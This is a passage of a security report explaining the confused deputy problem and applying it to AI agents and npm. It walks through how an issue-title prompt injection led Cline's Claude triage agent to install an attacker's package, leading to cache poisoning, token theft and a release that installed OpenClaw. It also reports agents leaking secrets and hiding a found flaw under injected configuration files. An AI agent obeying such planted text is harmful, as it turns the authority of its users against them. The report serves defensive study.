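# The confused deputy problem in AI agents and software supply chains

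## The confused deputy, and how agents and packages hold authority

A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses one party's authority to serve another party's request. Authority here means what a program can do to files, services, accounts or money because some system will accept its requests. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in 1988 after a compiler destroyed a company's billing records. The same pattern is common on the web, where a browser uses its user's passwords and also carries out the instructions of whatever page the user has open. The Waterken project's site compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because there is no way to specify whether a request comes from the user or only from the page.

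The confused deputy problem recurs in AI agents and software packages. An agent may read text from strangers while it holds its user's logins, and a package can run code with the rights of the developer who installs it. In February 2026, an attack on the coding assistant Cline installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on developers' machines.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy calls the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The events happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a Fortran compiler that Tymshare kept in a system directory named SYSX, and they could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

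Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Customers were not supposed to write in that directory, so the compiler needed its own permission. The staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write files in its home directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX.

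Then a customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information. Later retellings, including the one in Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), usually simplify this by having the compiler keep the billing records itself, whereas in the original the compiler had no reason to access the billing file.

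Every part worked as its makers intended. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. The debugging code wrote its output to the file the customer had named. Hardy thinks this code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice the error, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would have been unclear.

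If the compiler had checked file names, a rule against writing in other directories would have broken a useful feature, since customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers could not have foreseen the need for a rule against SYSX, because the directory name did not exist when they wrote the code. Such a rule would also have blocked users with legitimate access to SYSX who might want output there. A rule against BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and Tymshare would have had to revise the compiler whenever another was added.

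Changing the operating system's rules didn't work either. Each clause that let programs open more files created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had been working. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare eventually added a "switch hats" system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before making a request. The compiler could then ask to open BILL with the customer's authority, and the request would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call.

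A narrower licence would not have fixed the fault either. If the compiler could have written only to STAT in SYSX, the billing file would have survived, but a customer could still have named STAT and wiped the statistics. Alan Karp, a participant in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), objects on similar grounds to current advice to use least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Karp says least privilege solves other problems. It does limit the damage, which would have helped a good deal at Tymshare.

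Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It got one kind from the customer who ran it and the other from Tymshare through the licence. The programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file.

It is surprisingly hard to turn this into a definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers four conditions. Write U for the user, D for the deputy, and (o, r) for a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when

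1. U does not have (o, r),
2. D does have (o, r),
3. U sends D a request, and
4. D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

The customer, the compiler and the right to write BILL satisfy all four, but so do the customer, the compiler and the right to write STAT. The customer could not write the statistics file, and running the compiler caused the compiler to write it, as Tymshare wanted. The definition therefore covers much ordinary service as well as the fault. Karp's one-line version, repeated in the thread *Confused deputy* (2026), is that a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. This is a better definition because it includes BILL, which the customer named, and excludes STAT, which the compiler's own code named. Nobody deceived the compiler, and Mark Miller adds in the same thread that the attack, despite its name, has nothing to do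 with confusing the deputy.

### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

Mainstream operating systems control access to files with access lists. An access list is attached to a resource, such as a file, and records who may do what with it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives the example of a word processor. When someone clicks "save", the operating system checks whether that person may write to the file. It cannot check whether the person asked for that write, so it would also let the word processor encrypt every other file the person owns.

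Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that applies to whatever a program does, without the program selecting which permission it is using. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. A Unix program, for example, presents no credential when it asks to open a file.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (This meaning is unrelated to what an AI model can do.) Anyone can type a file name, so a name cannot safely grant access by itself. A program gets a capability by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from somebody who already has it.

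With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a reference to STAT, and the customer would have supplied a reference to the file for debugging output. The statistics code would have used the first reference and the debugging code the second. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have had no reference to supply, and typing the file's name would not have helped because the compiler would no longer have opened files by name. Unix allows something similar. Lecture slides from UT Austin, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file with its own limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler.

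Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties. The first requires a program to select the authority it uses, and they consider the confused deputy problem hopeless without it. Selection alone still leaves room for mistakes, because a program with several permissions may try each one until the request succeeds. The second, stronger property combines the name of a resource with the permission to use it, so anyone who directs the deputy to a resource must also supply that permission.

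Hardy left it as an exercise for readers to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Tyler Close of Hewlett-Packard Labs argued in *ACLs don't* (2009) that access lists cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because the information they need is lost from one message to the next. This limitation matters when one program passes work to another.

William Leslie pointed out in the 2026 thread that a programmer can recreate the confused deputy problem even with capabilities, by putting a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose an entry. Miller replied that a deputy is safe if it accepts only capabilities as a way of naming things, but that many normal programs cannot follow such a strict rule. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities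 cannot prevent every such attack, because some depend on implicit designation, where the attacker never hands the deputy an explicit reference. An agent can easily be open to this kind of attack, because it has a list of tools and what it reads affects which one it picks.

### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. A tool call is the model's request, with specific arguments, for outside software to do something, such as read a file, send an email or make a payment. The surrounding software carries out the request, usually with a credential that belongs to the user or to the company operating the agent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf, so manipulating the text it reads can cause wrong actions, whereas before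 it could cause only wrong text.

Prompt injection is the usual way to do this. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, intending the model to treat it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system, which makes the attack "indirect".

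David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it is given, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the risk. He advises using deterministic software to limit what the model can do, and avoiding models where the remaining risk is too high.

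*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between Hardy's compiler and an AI agent. The compiler followed fixed code, while an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. The agent's authority is spread over a chain of people, operators, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas the compiler's customer had to make an explicit request.

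The literature uses "confused deputy" for two situations that call for different checks. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can access the personnel database and answers, although the employee has no access. Checking the employee's permissions would stop this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the other situation, in which an outsider's text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the outsider's goal. If the agent is working for a user who is allowed to read the files and send the emails involved, checking the user's permissions would not stop this.

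Many systems divide the work among several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task, and a sub-agent is an agent that receives part of it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that such a handover passes on authority as well as data, which is easier to overlook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* works through a case:

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
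2. One of the messages contains text that requests a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, and drops the restriction that the task was read-only.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email started the payment. The sub-agent is also unlikely to object, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

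### Packages and build workflows

Programmers build software largely from packages that other people have written. A tool called a package manager downloads these packages from a public store called a package registry. The most important registry for this report is npm, which serves JavaScript developers and has a package manager of the same name. Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on, so developers end up running code from people they have never heard of.

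Some of that code can run before the developer uses the package. A lifecycle script is a command in a package that the package manager runs automatically during installation. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, there are several kinds, including ones that run before, during and after the install step, and they can be any kind of executable file. They have few proper uses, mainly compiling code for the particular machine. An attacker can use one to run a program with the developer's authority as soon as the install begins.

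At the time of the Cline attack, npm ran the install scripts of dependencies by default. Version 12 changed this in July 2026. It blocks the scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A developer can list the blocked scripts, approve some and record the choice in the project's files. Approved packages can then run their install scripts automatically, as before.

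A maintainer needs the registry's permission to release a new version of a package. A publish token is a bearer token, so it gives this permission to whoever presents it. Some npm tokens also skipped two-factor authentication. Until a change in the summer of 2026, an attacker with a leaked token of this kind could take over the account, create more tokens or add a maintainer, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains. GitHub expects to stop these tokens from publishing directly around January 2027.

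Automated build workflows often hold publish tokens. GitHub's *Workflows* documentation defines a workflow as a configurable process that runs one or more jobs when an event triggers it. The event may be a new release, a proposed code change, or a new issue, which almost anyone can open on a public project. A workflow that strangers can trigger may be dangerous even if it has few permissions. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) describes attackers who run code in a minor workflow and then tamper with a cache, a store of reusable files that workflows share. When a more privileged workflow later loads the altered files, the attackers reach the credentials used for publishing. In June 2026 GitHub made the shared cache read-only for workflows with untrusted triggers.

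Hardy would call a malicious package a Trojan horse rather than a confused deputy, because the package is hostile and nobody has misdirected it. He describes the Trojan horse as the companion problem, in which a program gets the authority of whoever runs it, whatever it then does. The package manager is closer to the compiler in Hardy's example of a confused deputy, because it uses the developer's authority to run a command that the package's publisher chose.

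Specialists disagree about such cases. In the thread *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), Karp imagined a case in which Alice asks Bob's service which of her files to update, and Bob dishonestly names the wrong one. Gernot Heiser answered that Bob was a "malicious trustee", since Alice had in effect trusted him with all her data. Karp replied that Bob had no permission to write anything and only told Alice where to write. Karp's remedy is the same as in Hardy's case, which is to give Bob capabilities for the files he may choose among, so that he can direct Alice to no others. Karp's view seems more useful, because an agent that follows directions from a web page or a tool is in much the same position as Alice.

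### Four questions

Karp has proposed a short test for designs. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service as an argument. If Bob cannot call Carol with Alice's permissions, the design is vulnerable. For an attack that has already happened, four questions are more practical:

1. Who supplied the authority?
2. Who chose the action?
3. What did the system check?
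4. What could the check not detect?

Delegation always separates the party that grants a permission from the party that uses it. That separation becomes a problem when the second party chooses an action that the first did not mean to allow, and the permission check cannot detect it.

| | Hardy's compiler | The invoice agent | An install script in a malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the authority? | Tymshare, through the licence for SYSX | Whoever gave the finance sub-agent its credential | The developer who ran the install |
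| Who chose the action? | The customer who named BILL | The author of the email | The publisher of that version of the package |
| What did the system check? | Whether the compiler could write in SYSX | Whether the credential was valid | Whether the developer's account could open the files and run the command |
| What could the check not detect? | That the file name came from the customer | That the user had asked only for a summary | That the developer wanted a library and knew nothing of the command |

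## How the Cline compromise put a second agent on developers' machines

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that edits files, runs terminal commands and operates a browser for a programmer. It is available as a code editor extension or as a command-line program distributed through npm. On 17 February 2026 an intruder published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate agent they had not asked for.

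The two main accounts are *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). Khan published his account eight days before the release and added to it afterwards. Cline published the post-mortem after the release. The accounts agree on how an outsider could have reached the publish token, and neither identifies the person who used it.

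### From an issue title to the publish tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow to have Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each new issue and write a first response. Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Each new issue started Claude through a ready-made component called claude-code-action.

Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (2025) explains that, by default, this component runs only for people with write permission on the repository. Cline turned that check off so the agent could answer strangers. Cline also gave Claude a shell, which let Claude run any command on the temporary machine GitHub provides for each job. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

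An attacker could therefore write a title that read like part of the task. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository, using a title that mentioned a tool error and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed it in every attempt. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline but led to a commit in a fork, which is someone else's copy of a project. GitHub makes commits in a fork reachable through the original project's address, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The package had a lifecycle script, which npm ran before Claude could look at it.

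The triage agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it used the shell access Cline had given it to run a stranger's command. Cline later wrote that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The maintainers had limited the triage workflow to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was the key to Anthropic's service. Cline kept its publish tokens in other workflows, but an attacker could get the tokens through the cache.

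At the time, every workflow on a project's main branch could read and write the project's shared cache, even if it didn't need a cache. This access was automatic, so someone reviewing the triage workflow's permissions could easily have missed it. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded its packages from that cache and held the publish tokens.

A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows past 10 GB, and in November 2025 it began doing this immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered files under the names the nightly workflow used. Khan had already released Cacheract, a tool that demonstrated the technique. The next nightly release would load the altered files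 and run the attacker's code in the workflow that held the tokens.

The three tokens were for npm and the two stores that carry Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Separate tokens for test versions, which Cline might have had, would not have protected the regular releases. Both extension stores tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could also publish the main one. On npm, Cline used the same package for test versions and regular releases. The regular release process loaded nothing from the cache and, Cline told Khan, required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could bypass it.

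### The failed rotation and version 2.3.0

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and emailed once more on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began revoking its old credentials and issuing new ones.

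Cline rotated the tokens for the two extension stores. For npm, its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the type of token that had been exposed.

On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. On 17 February Cline wrote to Khan again to admit that it had been wrong about the npm token.

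In the emails that Khan reproduces, Cline offered only reassurance on 11 February. The exposed token stayed active until the 17th, which is why the intruder could still publish with it. Some later accounts get this wrong. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) states that Cline discovered the error and rotated the credentials again on the 11th. Snyk also lists a second rotation on that date, although its main text describes the events correctly.

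Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC that day. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compares it with the previous release, 2.2.3. The intruder had raised the version number and added one line, a lifecycle script that used npm to install the latest OpenClaw for use anywhere on the machine. Cline's program file was byte-for-byte identical to the old one.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring service flagged the release after 14 minutes. A user account had published it by hand, without the signed record of origin that came with earlier releases. Cline released a clean version 2.4.0 at 19:23 UTC and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory. The exposure therefore lasted about eight hours.

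Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. grith's headline turns these into 4,000 machines, but a build server may fetch the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to scan them. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the package was downloaded 418,545 times in the 30 days up to the attack. That averages about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 is close to the package's normal traffic, which includes automated downloads. The only indication of actual installations is vague. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day.

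### The chain under the four questions

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to each link. The two rows about the cache follow the route Khan described, which the attacker probably took.

| Link | Who supplied the authority? | Who chose the action? | What did the system check? | What could the check not detect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triage agent runs a command | Cline, which gave the agent a shell | The author of the issue title | Whether this user could start the agent (everybody could) and whether the agent could use the shell | That the command came from the title and not from Cline |
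| The triage job writes to the cache | GitHub, which gave every workflow on the main branch access | The author of the install script | Whether the job ran on the main branch | That a stranger's code was writing the files |
| The nightly workflow loads the files | Cline, which gave this workflow the publish tokens | Whoever altered the files | Whether the cache entry had the expected name | That the contents had changed |
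| Cline rotates its npm token | Cline, through the token it left active | Cline's staff, who deleted a different token | Whether npm's page listed any active tokens | A token missing from that page |
| An intruder publishes version 2.3.0 | Cline, through the same token | Whoever held the token | Whether the token was valid | That the holder did not work for Cline |
| A developer installs version 2.3.0 | The developer | The publisher of version 2.3.0 | Whether the developer's account could run the script | That the developer wanted only Cline |

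The triage agent was a confused deputy, but not every row describes one. The publishing step was ordinary theft, since a bearer token works for anyone who holds it, and the failed rotation was a human mistake. Whether the final installation counts is debatable.

Still, a better answer in almost any row would have stopped this attack. Khan recommended that Cline limit the triage agent to reading files and a few commands for handling issues, keep caches out of any workflow that holds publish tokens, and publish test versions under a separate name with separate credentials. Cline went further on some points, removing the triage agents altogether and ending its use of long-lived npm tokens. Its staff must now test the old credential whenever they rotate one, to confirm that it no longer works.

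### What investigators know about the attacker

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, searched a public archive of GitHub activity using an AI tool called Raptor. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to issue #8904 on Cline's repository. An account called "glthub-actions", with an L where "github" has an I, opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Its title was a request for Claude to install a package from the account's fork, which contained a script that would download and run another script. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". Over the next three days it opened and closed several more issues.

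This was twelve days before Khan published anything. The attacker had probably found his public test copy of the repository, where anyone could read his trial issues from 2 January onwards. The title of issue #8904 closely followed one of them. Khan told Bargury that the account was not his. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) quotes an update in which he also says that he never ran overt tests on Cline's own repository.

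Cline had already removed the triage workflow by 17 February, so Snyk's statement that somebody exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it is misleading. The intruder that day needed only the token. If the token came from the nightly workflow, somebody must have taken it before Cline closed that route on 9 February.

The evidence for the middle of the attack is weaker. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed, with a clean-up step stopping before it produced any output. Khan recognised this as a typical sign of Cacheract and concluded that somebody had poisoned the cache. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but he could not be sure. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), calls issue #8904 the confirmed entry point. The archive confirms that somebody opened the issue, but the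 issue's title doesn't prove that Claude obeyed it. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Still, Khan's successful tests, the timing and the failed jobs make his route by far the most likely explanation.

It is also unclear whether the same person stole the token and used it. Bargury attributes both to the owner of the glthub-actions account "with HIGH confidence". But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of the investigation, lists as an open question whether a third person had obtained the stolen tokens and published version 2.3.0. The anonymous email to Khan does not settle this, since either the account owner or a third person could have sent it.

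Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for vulnerabilities in the hope of a reward. Shortly before the attack on Cline, the same account had tried a different injection on a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. This theory would fit the harmless payload, but it does not explain why a bounty hunter would wait almost three weeks and then publish to real users.

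### The dispute over severity

Cline called the payload benign and its effect on users low, and the official advisory also lists the severity as "low". Plate agreed, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the script did not install or start its Gateway, the background service through which it operates. Plate thought the incident had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack" and saw no need for affected users to change their passwords or keys.

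Likhith considered OpenClaw exceptionally dangerous to install on somebody's machine. The agent has access to the terminal and the whole disk, and it can read any password or key that its user can read. Its Gateway accepts commands, keeps running in the background and starts again after a reboot. Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw in older versions that let an attacker take full control of the Gateway.

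The facts of this attack support Plate's case more than Likhith's. Likhith's argument mostly depends on a running Gateway, which the script did not set up. The flaw did not apply either, because OpenClaw's developers had fixed it in January and the script installed the latest version. An unevaluated agent acts with a person's authority although neither that person nor their organisation chose, configured or tested it. OpenClaw did not yet fit this definition on the affected machines, because it could not act until somebody or something started it.

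That step may be easy for an attacker who already has some access. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who argued that an attacker who can send prompts to an installed agent doesn't need custom malware: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Security software may also ignore the agent because it looks like an ordinary developer tool. Snyk advised people to replace any credentials stored on an affected machine, which is more cautious than Plate's advice and sensible for anyone who can't tell whether OpenClaw ever ran.

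The critics also raised an objection that does not depend on the Gateway. Bargury thought the low rating was absurd because an intruder had gained the power to publish anything under Cline's name. The company grith, which is developing a security product for coding agents, argued that the next attacker would not choose a harmless payload, and that the developers had never evaluated the second agent or consented to it. SafeDep similarly pointed out that the same script could have installed a password-stealing program.

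The two sides are partly rating different things. In the log of Bargury's own investigation, the vulnerability is rated high and the actual impact low, which seems right. The vulnerability was arguably worse than the npm release suggests, because until 9 February the attacker may also have held working tokens for the two extension stores. Cline reports more than five million installs, and many editors update their extensions automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions in either store, but that was because of what the attacker chose to do, as Cline had little in place to prevent a much more harmful release.

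### Other agents that strangers can trigger

Seventeen days before Cline added its triage agent, Daelman of Aikido Security publicly warned that the same setting was "extremely dangerous". In his team's tests, an attacker who could start Claude this way could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This worked even if the workflow did not paste the issue into the prompt, because Claude could fetch the issue's text on its own.

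Daelman's team found the same general weakness at five or more Fortune 500 companies and in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. In a private copy of that repository with test credentials, the team opened an issue with hidden instructions, and the triage agent copied its secret keys into the text of the issue. On a public project, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the problem within four days.

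In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how common the weakness is. They collected 13,392 workflows that use AI components and wrote a program to trace where text from strangers could end up. The program flagged 519 workflows, and the team reviewed these by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of all those collected. The exploitable workflows were in 440 repositories. Nobody had previously reported 343 of these workflows. In 86.5% of cases, the attacker's text came from the title or body of an issue, as it did at Cline.

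The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the team found 13 real vulnerabilities when they checked 400 warnings that other tools had raised and theirs had not. But most of the 496 gave an attacker less power than Cline's workflow did. In 84.5% of them, a script acted on the model's answer, for example by adding the labels the model had chosen for an issue. OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent had such a labelling workflow. About 62% let an attacker influence shell commands or other tools. Wang and colleagues did not trace what an attacker could then reach through a shared cache, so their figures do not show how many projects were open to the whole Cline attack.

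Their data suggest that default settings matter a great deal. Of 1,033 components they examined, only 21 had a setting for who may start the model. One was claude-code-action, the component Cline used, which by default stops strangers from starting the model. It appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 of the confirmed cases. A more basic version without this check appeared in only 227 workflows but accounted for 20 cases. The comparison is rough because projects may use the two for different jobs. But few projects add a check of their own. Among 881 workflows where a stranger's text could reach the model or a later script, 335 had effective protection from the component, and only 56 had any written by the project's developers.

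Khan's trouble reaching Cline was not unusual either. Wang and colleagues chose 187 of the new vulnerabilities to report first and found no private way to report 102 of them. They had received 26 replies by the time they wrote their paper, and in 24 of those cases maintainers had accepted or fixed the problem.

Newer models are better at ignoring instructions from strangers, but this depends on where the instructions appear. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by running attacks on real GitHub workflows in their own temporary repositories. In the main comparison, six models resisted every attack that came in the text of an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

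The attackers did much better with configuration files. Coding agents look for a project file that contains the maintainers' standing instructions. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request, and the workflow then loads it before the agent reviews the request. Both attacks that used this method worked on seven of the nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the test. In one, the file told Claude that another team would review certain security code, and Claude failed to report a flaw it had caught without the file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks.

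*GitInject* ran each attack five times, and five failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The results also don't contradict Khan's tests, which used Claude Opus 4.5, a model that was not among the nine in *GitInject*. His title asked for a routine installation, whereas the issue attack that Claude resisted in *GitInject* asked it to post a token.

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulated tests would have found these problems. They ran 14 attacks that had worked on GitHub in three well-known test environments, where software imitates the agent's tools. One environment missed ten of the attacks and the other two missed all of them. The simulated machines mostly lacked the things that made the attacks work, such as a credential that GitHub's standard download step leaves on the disk. A shared cache is also part of the agent's surroundings, and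 testing only the model would not have revealed it.

The team then tested several defences against nine pull-request attacks, all of which worked on unprotected workflows. Limiting the agent's tools stopped four, but had no effect on attacks that tried to make the agent overlook a flaw, because those need no tools. Also keeping the GitHub token off the disk and removing text files that could contain instructions stopped seven. With these three measures in place, the agents could complete four of five legitimate review tasks. Adding a rule that only trusted authors could start the agent stopped all nine attacks, but the agents could then complete only three of the five tasks. Cline had turned off a similar check because it wanted its agent to respond to everyone.

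## How an installed package inherits the developer's authority, and how to limit it

When a developer runs an npm install command, the shell starts npm, and npm starts any lifecycle scripts that its settings allow. Each new process inherits the user identity of the process that started it. When a script tries to open a file, the operating system checks that identity, so the script can open any file the developer can open.

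A package's install script runs with the developer's permissions, which for most programmers give access to source code, cloud credentials, server login keys and perhaps a token for publishing packages. The script also normally gets a copy of the environment variables, where many people keep passwords. It has no administrator rights unless the developer ran the install with them, but it rarely needs any because the valuable files belong to the developer. On a build server, it gets the server's credentials instead. The programming blog coderbyheart concludes that the contents of a malicious package barely matter, because the attack consists of getting the package's code to run.

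A script can also install other software that remains after the original package is gone. npm treated OpenClaw as a separate program, so updating Cline did not remove it, and Cline had to give users a second command to uninstall it. In a discussion of grith's article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader noted that OpenClaw does nothing until somebody gives it a key for a language model, and asked why the attacker had not installed an ordinary remote-control program.

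### Deputy or Trojan horse

In the Cline attack, the triage agent was a confused deputy, while the altered package was closer to a Trojan horse, which Hardy treated as a separate problem. Hardy wrote that a person who runs a program "yields his authority" to it. The added script used the authority each developer had yielded to do what its author wanted.

The two problems need different fixes. Tymshare's "switch hats" call helped a legitimate compiler, but it would not stop a malicious install script, which has only the developer's authority and is written to misuse it. The only protection is to give the script less authority.

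grith uses the term more widely and calls the incident "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy". In its version, the developer authorises Cline to act on their behalf, and the compromised Cline delegates that authority to an agent the developer never evaluated. This isn't quite what happened, because Cline's own program was unchanged and did not need to run. The script installed OpenClaw before anyone started Cline.

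The argument for the wider usage is stronger when npm is treated as the deputy, since npm ran the publisher's command. Asking why it did so also points to a change in npm, which GitHub eventually made. A search for Trojan horses would have found little, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and npm's security audit had no malware to detect.

Both usages describe ambient authority, and Hardy's remedy would have covered both cases. If an install script had received references only to its own folder and a compiler, it could not have installed an agent, whether the script's author was hostile or careless. Mainstream operating systems do not run programs this way by default, so developers rely on partial controls at different points in the chain.

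### Publishing from a named workflow

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived publish token. It became generally available on npm in July 2025, seven months before the Cline attack. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how it works:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
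3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and returns a publish credential that expires within minutes.

Cline adopted trusted publishing after the attack. grith claims that this change alone would have prevented the attack, but it would have stopped the 17 February release only if Cline had also removed its old token. npm still accepts ordinary tokens for a package that uses trusted publishing, unless the maintainer forbids them, and Cline had left active a token that it thought it had deleted.

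Many maintainers had reasons to keep a long-lived token. Until September 2026, a package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, which was awkward for a project like Cline that published test versions and regular releases of the same package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that such projects had to find workarounds or keep a token. Maintainers also needed a token to move release tags, the labels that mark a version as "latest" or "beta", until the change described in GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026).

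Trusted publishing would not have protected the nightly workflow from altered files in the cache. An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, followed almost the same route in May 2026 even though TanStack used trusted publishing. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, explains the steps. An outsider proposed a code change, and a workflow ran it with the main project's rights. That code altered the shared cache. The release workflow later loaded the altered files, and code in them took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The attackers released 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages, and their worm spread to more than 170 packages.

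With trusted publishing, an attacker inside Cline's nightly workflow could probably still have published a malicious version from there, but could not have saved a token and used it two weeks later. This is an improvement because Cline closed the route through the cache on 9 February, though it would not have helped anyone who installed a malicious version before then.

Attackers can also pass the check by taking over a maintainer's account. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a program that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code within the project. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not its branch, so the attacker didn't need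 to change the protected main branch.

### The abandoned-name flaw

In October 2026 the company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing that it called SlugFest. A "slug" is a repository's GitHub address, which consists of the owner's name and the repository's name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm recorded only the slug when a maintainer set up trusted publishing.

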